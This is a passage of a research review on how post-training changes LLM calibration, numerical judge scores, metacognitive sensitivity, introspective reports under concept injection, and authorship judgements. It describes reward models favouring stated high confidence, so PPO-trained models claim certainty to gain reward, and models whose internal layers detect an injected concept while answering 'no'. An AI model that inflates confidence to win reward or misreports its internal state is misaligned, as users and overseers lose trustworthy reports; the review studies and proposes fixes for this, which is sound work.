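RLHF could also teach a model to state too much confidence, if the reward model gives higher scores to answers that claim certainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added a line to each answer stating a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3).

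The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with an added line stating high confidence than with one stating low confidence, even if it was the worse answer in its pair. When the high-confidence line was added to the worse answer and the low-confidence line to the better one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without the added lines.

A language model trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward by claiming high confidence after every answer. Leng and colleagues tested this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. In one run, they trained Llama 3 8B with the ordinary reward model and included some prompts that asked for a confidence score. ECE was higher than after PPO without those prompts in 9 of 12 combinations of test and answer format. On a counting task, the AUC of the stated confidence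 was .5, so the scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence against ordinary PPO is less clear. Leng and colleagues conclude that it makes calibration worse than supervised fine-tuning alone, but for Llama 3 8B, PPO lowered ECE in 9 of the 12 combinations, partly because the model got more answers right. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, PPO reduced the error rate from .452 to .261 and ECE from .437 to .257. If a model's stated confidence is always near 100%, its ECE is about equal to its error rate, so any gain in accuracy lowers ECE even if the confidence is no more informative. The AUC was .51 before PPO and .52 after.

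Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M changes the reward model, training it further on answers with high and low confidence attached. The loss for each pair of answers is

−log σ( R(c, high) − R(c, low) ) − log σ( R(r, low) − R(r, high) )

where R is the reward model's score, c the chosen answer and r the rejected one. The loss falls when high confidence earns more than low confidence on the chosen answer, and less on the rejected one.

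PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence line, scores the answer alone, and then computes

reward = q + 2(q − m)(s − 0.5)

where q is that score, m a running average of recent scores, and s the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. An answer with a score of 3 earns 4.6 if the model claims 90 percent confidence and 1.8 if it claims 20 percent. For an answer with a score of −1, the same claims earn −2.6 and 0.2. High confidence now pays only when the answer is better than average.

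PPO-M and PPO-C both brought confidence closer to accuracy. On commonsense questions answered directly by Llama 3 8B, ECE was .173 with ordinary PPO, .121 with PPO-M and .046 with PPO-C, while accuracy stayed at about 77 percent. But AUC was .58, .56 and .58 in the same order, so the confidence ratings were no better at identifying mistakes. For Mistral 7B on science questions, PPO-M cut ECE from .097 to .011 while AUC fell from .55 to .51. A model that is right 89 percent of the time can get a low ECE and an AUC near .5 by giving every answer about 89 percent confidence.

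These methods tie a language model's confidence to the reward model's score for its answer, without using correct answers in training. That score is based on raters' preferences, so if raters prefer a fluent mistake, both methods will reward the language model for being confident in it.

### Scores that cluster around 8

Concentration also affects judges that give numerical scores. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the base and trained versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The tasks included rating translations in seven language pairs and corrections of grammatical errors in one English and two Japanese datasets. Each model rated every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 9. Sato and colleagues discarded replies that were not numbers, moved out-of-range scores to the nearest end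 of the scale, and averaged the rest.

The trained judges' scores clustered heavily around 8, while the base models' scores varied more. Sato and colleagues measured this clustering by kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when most scores are close together and a few are far away. A judge that gave 99 of every 100 translations an 8 and the other a 2 would have a kurtosis of 95. For English–German translations, Gemma's kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128 after training, and Mistral's from 0.41 to 53.

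Kurtosis rose after training in all 12 grammar comparisons but in only 15 of the 28 translation comparisons. On translation, it rose for Gemma in all seven language pairs but for Qwen only in English–German. Kurtosis is an imperfect measure of how much of the scale a judge uses. If a judge gave half the translations a 2 and the other half an 8, its scores would have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, even though it used only two scores.

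Even so, the trained judges' scores correlated more strongly with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons and 8 of the 12 grammar comparisons. The table gives the correlation before and after training for three of the ten datasets.

| Judge | English–German | Romanian–English | English grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | .33 → .08 | .49 → .59 | .22 → .43 |
| Mistral 7B | .11 → .20 | .30 → .66 | .03 → .25 |
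| Llama 3 8B | .33 → .35 | .57 → .77 | .32 → .18 |
| Qwen2 7B | .33 → .38 | .74 → .78 | .31 → .37 |

All four exceptions in translation came from Gemma, and the largest was its fall from .33 to .08 on English–German. In grammar, Llama got worse on all three datasets and Qwen on one, by only .01. The general improvement may partly reflect that the base models were weak judges. A wide spread of scores is no advantage if it is mostly noise, and Sato and colleagues suggest that the base models' varied scores may be partly random because these models follow instructions poorly.

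Across models and datasets, higher kurtosis was associated with lower agreement with people, with a correlation of −.60 for both translation and grammar. But clustering may not be the cause. A judge that cannot tell good translations from bad ones may default to a safe score, so poor judgement could cause the clustering. The material matters too, since human scores were more clustered for English–German than for any other language pair, and translations of similar quality are harder for any judge to rank.

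### How ties discard information

Bunching scores together can do more damage than raising them all equally. If a judge adds one point to every score, subtracting the point restores the original marks, but no formula can recover the order of items from scores that have become identical. Suppose a judge's underlying assessments of six translations are 8.4, 8.2, 8.0, 7.8, 7.6 and 6.1, in the same order as the human ratings. Rounded to whole numbers, the scores become 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 6. Of the 15 possible pairs, only the five that include the last translation keep their order, and the other ten become ties. If each tie counts as half, the share of correctly ordered pairs falls from 100 to 67 percent.

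When a judge gives two translations the same score, its token probabilities may still show which one it rates higher. Suppose it gives one translation an 8 with probability .80, a 9 with .15 and a 7 with .05, and gives the other the same probabilities with 9 and 7 swapped. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 8.1 and 7.9. Sampling can often reveal such a difference, because ten samples for the same translation will all be 8 only about 11 percent of the time. If training raises the probability of an 8 to .98 for both translations, that chance rises to 82 percent, so ten samples usually won't reveal the order, although the probabilities still may.

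Sato and colleagues averaged ten sampled scores, so their results could include this kind of loss. Gemma's low correlation on English–German may mean that training damaged its ability to judge translations, or that it kept this ability but its score probabilities differ too little between translations for ten samples to show it. Comparing probability-weighted averages before and after training would help distinguish the two.

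Some evidence comes from their attempts to spread out the scores on English–German translation and English grammar, where clustering was strong. Raising the sampling temperature reduced kurtosis, but agreement with people was best at the models' default settings, 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the others. Higher temperatures add random variation as well as exposing real differences.

They also tried distribution calibration, which gives less weight to scores the judge uses more often than people do and more weight to scores it uses too rarely. On English–German, this cut Gemma's kurtosis from 128 to 48, but its correlation with human scores stayed at .08. Llama's correlation improved slightly there, from .35 to .38. On English grammar, however, it fell from .18 to .02, even though kurtosis dropped from 3.5 to 1.0. A more human-like distribution of scores therefore does not ensure that better answers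 get higher scores.

Changing the scale worked best. On English–German, a scale from 1 to 100 raised Gemma's correlation from .08 to .14, still well below the base model's .33 on the original scale. On English grammar, a scale from 1 to 5 raised Mistral's correlation from .25 to .33 and Llama's from .18 to .25, but lowered Qwen's from .37 to .35. No scale was best for every model and task, so a user would need some human-scored examples to choose one. The gains show that part of the poor performance came from how the judge had to report its scores.

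Sato and colleagues tested only numerical scores and left open whether training affects verbal labels and rankings similarly. Labels can cluster, as in Laubrock's authorship task, where models often gave nearly every text the same label. Asking a judge to choose between two answers rules out tied scores, but the choice may depend on which answer comes first.

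## Whether models still know when they are wrong

An overconfident judge is still useful if it is less confident when it is wrong, because its user can then tell which verdicts to recheck. Post-training could damage this ability without making the judge less accurate, so it needs a separate measure. Psychologists call the ability type-2 or metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. They distinguish it from type-1 sensitivity, which d′ measures.

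### Separating self-knowledge from skill

The simplest measure of type-2 sensitivity is an AUC, here the probability that the judge was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one. This AUC also depends on skill at the task, because a skilled judge makes most of its errors on borderline cases, where its confidence is low anyway. When Servajean and Servajean asked GPT-5 and the other two models they tested to rate their confidence in each answer, the type-2 AUC had a rank correlation of .9 with d′.

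Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, who bases confidence on all the evidence behind each verdict, would need to produce the judge's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the judge's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. The M-ratio is 1 when the confidence ratings reflect all the available evidence and 0 when they carry no information about which verdicts are right.

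Suppose a judge with a d′ of 2 and a threshold at the midpoint grades 1,000 answers, half of them flawed. It gets 841 right and 159 wrong, and it states high confidence in 500 of the right verdicts. It also states high confidence in 57 of the wrong ones, compared with 23 for an ideal observer with the same d′. The judge is highly confident in 59 percent of its right verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones, the rates an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce. Its meta-d′ is therefore 1, and its M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, is .5. A user who rechecks every low-confidence verdict will find 102 of the judge's 159 errors, compared with 136 for the ideal observer.

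The measure has known limits. It assumes the bell curves of signal detection theory, and the ratio can exceed 1 if a judge gathers more evidence after giving its verdict. Servajean and Servajean also cite recent work that disputes whether the ratio is fully independent of task skill and general confidence.

A more serious problem arises with open questions, where the model writes an answer instead of choosing between two. Some researchers label each answer right or wrong and then calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that this forces the ratio close to 1 whatever the model's self-knowledge. An earlier version of that paper reported such ratios, and the version of July 2026 replaces them with

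metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

where H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right and I is the amount by which knowing the model's confidence reduces it. The result is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it reveals every error.

### Llama 3 before and after instruction tuning

Cacioli's earlier signal-detection study directly compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, then gave 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions to three models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 2, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli did not test a base version of Mistral, so only the two Llama models can show an effect of training.

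The evidence variable was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer the model wrote:

(1/L) · Σ log p(token)

where L is the number of tokens. The analysis measured how well this number separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, which makes it a test of type-2 sensitivity.

On the trivia questions at temperature 1, sensitivity (d_a, a version of d′ that allows for curves of unequal width) differed by only 0.055 between the base and instruct models, while the criterion differed by 0.480. Cacioli concludes that instruction tuning mainly changed the models' response policy, not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the criterion is hard to interpret because the models never accepted or rejected anything. It probably reflects how high their answer probabilities were overall.

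The other temperatures make the match in sensitivity look partly accidental.

| Temperature | AUC, base | AUC, instruct | d_a, base | d_a, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .751 | .738 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | .797 | .748 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| 1.0 | .836 | .773 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| 2.0 | .857 | .809 | 1.57 | 1.50 |

The instruct model's d_a is well above the base model's at low temperatures and slightly below it at high ones, with the crossing point near temperature 1. The base model has the higher AUC at every temperature, and at temperature 1 the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. If the evidence followed bell curves, AUCs of .836 and .773 would correspond to d_a values of 1.38 and 1.06, a gap of about 0.3. Cacioli notes that the evidence departs from bell curves, particularly for the instruct models, so AUC is probably the more reliable measure.

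AUC rose with temperature for every model on both sets of questions. Cacioli had predicted instead that temperature would move the criterion without changing sensitivity, as changing the rewards does in experiments with people. People in those experiments judge the same stimulus whatever the reward, but changing a model's temperature can change the answer for which confidence is measured. At a low temperature, a model nearly always writes its most probable answer, so it gives its errors a high probability. At a high temperature, it also writes improbable answers, which are mostly wrong and easy to identify by their low probability. The base model's accuracy fell from 59.2 percent at temperature 0.1 to 33.6 percent at temperature 2, even as its AUC improved.

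Sampling temperature also complicates the comparison between base and instruct models. Post-training concentrates probability on fewer answers, so an instruct model at temperature 1 may sample much like its base model at a lower temperature. The instruct model's AUC of .773 lies between the base model's AUCs at temperatures 0.1 and 0.5, so some of the gap may come from sampling rather than worse self-knowledge.

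The automatic scorer had also missed 30.1 percent of the correct answers in a check against human judgement. Cacioli's follow-up found that the miss rate differed between models, at 53 percent for one and 26 percent for another, because the scorer often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence. The corrected scorer accepts an answer if a recognised name for it appears anywhere in the reply. The new results below are at temperature 1 and on the trivia questions unless stated otherwise.

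| | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.8% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy on the more confident half | 74.0% | 82.8% |
| Type-2 AUC | .847 | .833 |
| Metacognitive information | .300 | .263 |
| Metacognitive information, Natural Questions | .145 | .157 |

The gap in AUC is now .014, less than a quarter of what it was. Better scoring explains little of this change, because the two models' AUCs in the follow-up were already .839 and .831 with the old labels. The follow-up also sorted answers by confidence into eight bins with similar numbers of answers, whereas the first study used 20 bins of equal width. An instruct model's probabilities are bunched, so equal-width bins could group many of them together and hide their order, although the first study reported that its AUCs hardly depended on the binning.

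The averages hide differences between subjects. On science and technology questions, metacognitive information was lower for the instruct model (.140) than for the base model (.256), but on sports questions it was higher (.350 versus .269). Training may have made the model's confidence less informative in some subjects and more informative in others.

One pair of models is weak evidence for any general claim. Both are versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, which Cacioli ran in compressed form, and the comparison covers all of the post-training without separating its stages. The instruct model also answered more questions correctly, so the two models' errors differ, and one set may be harder to detect. Of the answers that even the corrected scorer rejects, 18.4 percent are right. This rate varies between models by a factor of 2.4, which could easily produce or hide a gap of .014.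 Cox and colleagues found a larger loss in Llama 2, perhaps partly because they measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers rather than by token probabilities.

Token probabilities can fail to distinguish a model's own errors from correct answers. Cacioli also compared the probabilities that the models gave to correct answers from the dataset with those they gave to their own wrong answers. In most conditions the probabilities did not separate the two (d_a was about zero), although they did separate correct answers from randomly chosen wrong ones (d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4). The models did have information about which answers were correct, but their own errors were fluent enough to mask it. A judge that relies on probability could therefore prefer an error it would have made itself to a correct answer in unfamiliar wording.

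### Comparisons without a base model

Most recent studies of metacognition compare post-trained models with each other, so they cannot show how post-training affected it. Servajean and Servajean found M-ratios from about .65 to .90 for their three models, meaning that the confidence ratings were informative but reflected only part of the available evidence. None of the three was a base model, so post-training may have either lowered or raised these ratios.

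In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) studied how the choice of scale affects the confidence ratings given by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five other trained models. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most common ratings from each of the six main models made up at least 78 percent of its total. Gemini gave a rating of 100 to 68 percent of its answers, but only 79 percent of those answers were right. Every model had a higher M-ratio on a scale from 0 to 20, where Llama 4 Maverick's rose from .82 to .89. On a scale from 60 to 100, Maverick's fell to .63.

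Dai and Wang calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, so Cacioli's objection applies to their ratios. Still, their results suggest that if a base model and an assistant state their confidence on different scales, the scale alone could produce a difference that looks like an effect of training.

Whether a model withdraws an answer can also show its confidence. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 trained models 524 test items. On most items, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. Across five tasks, this difference averaged 39 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept nearly all its answers.

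The battery includes two 80-billion-parameter Qwen models with different post-training. The instruct version scored 29.5 points and the version trained for long reasoning scored 1.5, which suggests that the choice of post-training can strongly affect whether a model withdraws its errors. Because the battery has no base models, it can't show whether either version is better or worse than the base model.

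In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effect of post-training is not yet well established. They cite Cacioli's original M-ratios as a sign that training harms self-knowledge in science. Those ratios are now obsolete, but the corrected data show a science gap in the same direction. The survey also describes work by Sha and colleagues, who found that training small models on larger models' written reasoning made the small models' confidence less informative. That training concerned reasoning rather than alignment, and the experiments only involved manipulating digits.

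### Detecting a change in the model's own activations

Experiments on introspection also compare stages of training, but they test whether a model can report on its own internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this on the Claude models of Anthropic, where Lindsey works, using a method called concept injection. To inject the concept "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's activations during another conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that a thought might be injected and asked whether it detected one.

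Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best settings, with almost no false alarms when Lindsey injected nothing. Some older released models were reluctant to take part. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which share a base model with the released ones but have post-training designed to avoid refusals. These often did better, although some raised many false alarms. No base model scored above zero after subtracting false alarms.

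*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on models with public weights. It reports the following rates for Gemma 3 27B. Strength is the factor by which the researchers multiplied the concept pattern before adding it.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Strength | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | about 40% | 42% |
| Trained | 4 | 39% | 0% |
| Trained | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
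| Trained, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

At strength 4, the base and trained models have almost the same detection rate. Only the false alarm rate shows that the base model's reports are worthless, because the model reports a thought just as often when there is none. A stricter threshold could not make the base model match the trained model, because it would lower the base model's detection and false alarm rates together.

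The public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B show that the change occurs during direct preference optimization (DPO), the stage after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After SFT, the model's detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate. After DPO, it was 9.8 points above, with almost no false alarms. The LLM judge that scored the replies counted incoherent ones as "no", and injection can make replies incoherent, so the negative figure does not necessarily mean that the SFT model recognised injections and denied them.

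To find out which part of DPO mattered, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways. After standard DPO, detection exceeded false alarms by 14.4 points. The difference was −13.5 when the model was trained only to imitate the chosen answers, so exposure to good answers was not enough. It was 0.6 with shuffled preference labels and −21.8 with reversed ones. DPO also worked when applied directly to the base model, and it did not require any particular subject in the training data. This is fairly strong evidence that preference training can improve one kind of self-report, at least in this model.

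It is less clear what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false alarms in 30 control trials of a Qwen model or 50 of a Llama model, but when the models correctly reported that a concept had been injected, they often named the wrong one. (With so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as 10 percent for Qwen and 6 percent for Llama.) *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection is accurate but asks whether it requires any representation of the model's own state. A model might respond to an irregularity in its processing and then describe it in the terms the prompt supplies.

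Detecting a foreign pattern is different from detecting a mistake, because a wrong verdict can come from ordinary processing that contains nothing irregular.

### Ability and willingness to report

For the last row of the Gemma table, the researchers edited the trained model's activations to remove a single direction associated with refusing requests. Their theory was that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Detection rose by 53 points and false alarms by 7.3. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls the rise in false alarms modest and concludes that refusal training had suppressed a real ability.

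In signal detection terms, this result may be almost entirely a change in the model's threshold for reporting injections, not in its ability to detect them. A detection rate of 63.8 percent with 7.3 percent false alarms gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8. The unmodified model, which detected 10.8 percent, would have the same d′ if its true false-alarm rate were about 1 in 860, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Lindsey's helpful-only models, which detected injections better but had occasional false alarms, also fit this account.

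Other evidence suggests that a model can detect an injection and still answer "no". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found that when models coherently denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in control trials, but this information did not reach the final answer.

Encouraging a model to report more doesn't help much if it also reports more when nothing is there. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 3.3 70B a document favourable to the idea that models can introspect raised false alarms to 97 percent and reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Training can work better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained one additional vector on labelled examples with 400 concepts and added it to Gemma's activations. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 75 points without any false alarms, which a lower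 reporting threshold would not normally achieve. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* warns that fine-tuning on labelled examples of a task can create a new mechanism for it instead of revealing an existing ability.

Judges that grade answers face the same problem of willingness. In Cacioli's battery, DeepSeek R1 was right on every scored item in four tasks, yet it withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers across the five tasks that offered the choice. Its withdrawals were nearly unrelated to whether it was right, so someone who saw only these decisions might wrongly conclude that the model knew almost nothing.

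On present evidence, post-training has a clearer effect on what models report about themselves than on how well they detect their own errors. For Llama 3, the loss in type-2 sensitivity is small and uncertain, and sensitivity rose on one of the two sets of questions. Preference training improved OLMo's detection of injected concepts, while refusal training seems to have made Gemma report fewer of the injections it could detect. None of these studies tested whether checkpoints that became better at detecting injections also became better at recognising their own wrong answers.

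## How training changes the use of what a model represents

A model used as a judge can give worse verdicts after training even if its activations still contain the information needed for good ones. Laubrock tested for this in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main task was to decide whether a human or an AI had written a text. This task works well because the experimenter knows the correct answer and a model can reach it without recalling any facts.

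The texts were in German. Students wrote 61 short chat messages, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 239 on the same topics. Laubrock also compared 38 passages from a local newspaper with 65 from articles that GPT-5.4 had written using the same facts. The remaining texts were 119 chapter summaries from textbooks and 119 summaries of the same chapters by ChatGPT. The models are unlikely to have seen the chats or newspaper passages in training, so memorization probably did not affect those comparisons. But Laubrock cannot share any of these texts because of consent, confidentiality and copyright, so outsiders cannot repeat this part of the study.

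### Measuring answers and activations

Laubrock measured each answer by its log-odds:

log P("KI") − log P("Mensch")

"KI" and "Mensch" are German for AI and human, and P is the probability the model assigns to each word as its answer. Laubrock averaged the log-odds over both orders of the two options and calculated d′ from their AUC. Base and post-trained versions received the same plain prompt, so prompt format cannot explain any difference between them.

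Probes test whether the activations contain the same information. Laubrock records the model's activations after each layer at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Laubrock then trains a logistic regression, which serves as the probe, to predict authorship from these activations on texts with known authors, and tests it on texts not used in training. All versions of one original go into the same set, either training or test, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising a topic.

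Two thirds of the way through the network, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats (AUC about .83), 2.66 on the newspaper passages (about .97) and 3.70 on the textbook summaries (more than .99). With shuffled labels the AUC fell to .50, so the probes had not simply memorised their training texts.

The probes may have found little more than word statistics, though. A classifier that used only word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least .99 on the other two sets. A probe on the average input embedding, which describes the words before the network has processed them, had a d′ of 1.48 on the chats. These results show that ordinary cues of vocabulary and style were available at the position where the answer forms, so an answer that used them could have been right. They do not show that the models had formed a judgement about authorship.

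The cues also differed between kinds of text, and some features that marked AI writing in the newspaper passages marked human writing in the chats. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper passages to the chats, their d′ was about −0.5, which is below chance. A judge with one fixed idea of AI writing could therefore do well on one set and worse than chance on the other.

### Authorship judgements before and after training

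The models used little of this information in their own answers. The table gives d′ for each base model's answers, then for those of its final post-trained version.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper passages | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
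| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Because each model family contributes three comparisons, Laubrock averaged within families before calculating the overall mean change, which was −0.34 (95 percent confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a judge that started at chance, a fall of that size would lower the AUC from .50 to about .41. Average sensitivity fell in every family, but by only 0.10 in OLMo 2 and 0.06 in OLMo 3. An unfamiliar prompt format probably doesn't explain the decline, because the post-trained models still scored below their base models in 16 of the 18 comparisons when they received the question in their own chat template.

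The average decline is better supported than most of the individual ones. Laubrock repeated the test with a paraphrased prompt and with the question placed before the text. Across all three prompts, the mean change was −0.29 (interval −0.54 to −0.03), and 39 of 54 comparisons were declines. But only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with every prompt. With the question first, the mean decline was still 0.30, but two model families improved and the result was no longer statistically significant.

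Few of these changes would be visible in the models' printed verdicts, because the models often gave nearly every text the same answer. Other verdicts depended on the order of the options. The OLMo 2 base model called 89 percent of the chats AI-written with one order and none with the other. Verdicts varied from text to text both before and after training in only three comparisons, all with Gemma models, and in those d′ fell by 0.45 to 0.95.

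Three of the base models have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and most of the decline appeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example replies. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and ended at −0.44, while Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there. The conversational version of OLMo 3 was an exception on the chats, where its d′ fell only during preference training (DPO), to −0.30.

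To test whether the models merely had a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like, Laubrock placed 2, 8 or 16 labelled texts in the prompt before the one to be judged. Two examples made little difference. Sixteen reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, so part of the problem was that the models took the wrong features as signs of AI. The examples helped base models too, so both versions had made this mistake, but the post-trained version remained behind its base model in all five comparisons. On the chats, Gemma 3 4B reached a d′ of 0.48 before post-training and −0.27 after it.

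In an analysis of 34 text properties, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability in the chats as signs of AI, which may explain their mistake. The AI messages in this set instead used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate, which would not fit current models imitating a group chat. The data don't allow a direct test of this, and OLMo 2 treated the same properties as signs of human writing.

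The problem may be smaller in larger models. In pilot work, four commercial models each labelled at most 16 percent of the chats written by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as AI-written. But the models also rated their confidence, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings gave an AUC between .69 and .90, depending on the prompt. It could therefore rank the messages fairly well, and its errors came mainly from a poor threshold for labelling a message AI-written. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between .20 and .34, so it tended to rank the messages in the wrong order. The pilot included no base models, so it cannot show whether training caused either result.

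### Negated statements

Laubrock repeated the comparison on public data, with 748 pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training mostly helped on these statements. In the table, 4.54 is the highest d′ that a test of this size can give.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers after SFT | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
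| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Probes could recover the truth of nearly every statement from every model, before and after training. But the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, and their log-odds also separated true from false statements poorly. Base Apertus ranked the false statement as more likely to be true in about three of every four pairs. SFT corrected these problems in both models. The two Gemma models also improved, but their starting scores are less certain because the base versions put at most about a quarter of their probability on the two permitted answers.

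A further probe suggests what had gone wrong. Laubrock trained it on simple statements without "not" and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with d′ at −1.28 and −1.43. The signal it found apparently tracked whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the negation. After SFT, d′ for the same kind of probe was 0.69 and 3.05. Laubrock did not check whether the base models' answers followed this signal from statement to statement.

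Training had less room to improve the answers when they already used most of what the model represented. On affirmative statements about diverse facts, the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 1.79, compared with 2.15 for the probe, and the answers hardly changed with training. A large gap between the probe and the answers doesn't guarantee an improvement either. When the models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, the probes had a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, but the answers never exceeded 0.86. Most base models relied heavily on whether a review was positive, and post-training largely corrected this. Even so, the d′ of Gemma 3 4B's answers fell from 0.45 to 0.08, while Qwen3's rose from 0.06 to 0.50.

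The difference between authorship and negation may come from the training data. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. A sample of Apertus's data was similar. These results are consistent with the idea that training improves the kinds of judgement it includes examples of. However, Laubrock searched for set phrases, which misses requests worded differently, and many other tasks in the data, such as mathematics, could also teach a model to read negations carefully.

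### How strongly a stated base rate moves the answer

The prompts in which Laubrock stated the share of AI texts also show how much weight the models gave to that information. For an ideal observer, going from 20 to 80 percent raises the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(.8/.2) − ln(.2/.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models moved too little, by between 0.18 and 1.40. After post-training, five of the six moved too much, by between 3.67 and 10.93, while the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, hardly changed, at 1.21. If a text offers no evidence either way, an ideal observer's probability of "AI" goes from 20 to 80 percent. A shift of 0.18 centred on even odds would take a model's probability only from 48 to 52 percent. A shift of 10.93 would take it from 0.4 to 99.6 percent, so the stated share can outweigh almost anything in the text.

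Some of the increase reflects the models' probabilities becoming more extreme in general after post-training. Within one class of texts, the log-odds had a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.53 in the base models and between 0.61 and 2.89 in the post-trained ones. The stated share shifted the log-odds by 0.9 to 3.3 of these standard deviations in the base models and by 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained models, a much smaller difference than in the raw log-odds. The shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence gave the human share first.

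The shift was nearly uniform across texts in the base models but varied widely in most of the post-trained ones. A stated base rate can therefore change a post-trained judge's ranking of cases as well as its decision threshold. Telling such a judge that most answers in a batch are sound might change its verdicts far more than the information warrants, and affect some verdicts more than others.

### Where in the network the change sits

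A language model processes a prompt through several dozen layers, with one position for each token. Each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. In Laubrock's main prompt, the question followed the text, so information from the text could reach the answer only through the positions containing the question and the cue "Answer:".

Model stitching tests which layers a change depends on. A prompt runs through the lower layers of one version of a model, and the activations continue through the upper layers of another. The activations need no translation because both versions started from the same weights. If a hybrid of the base model's lower layers and the fine-tuned model's upper layers judges like the base model, the weights responsible for the difference are in the lower layers.

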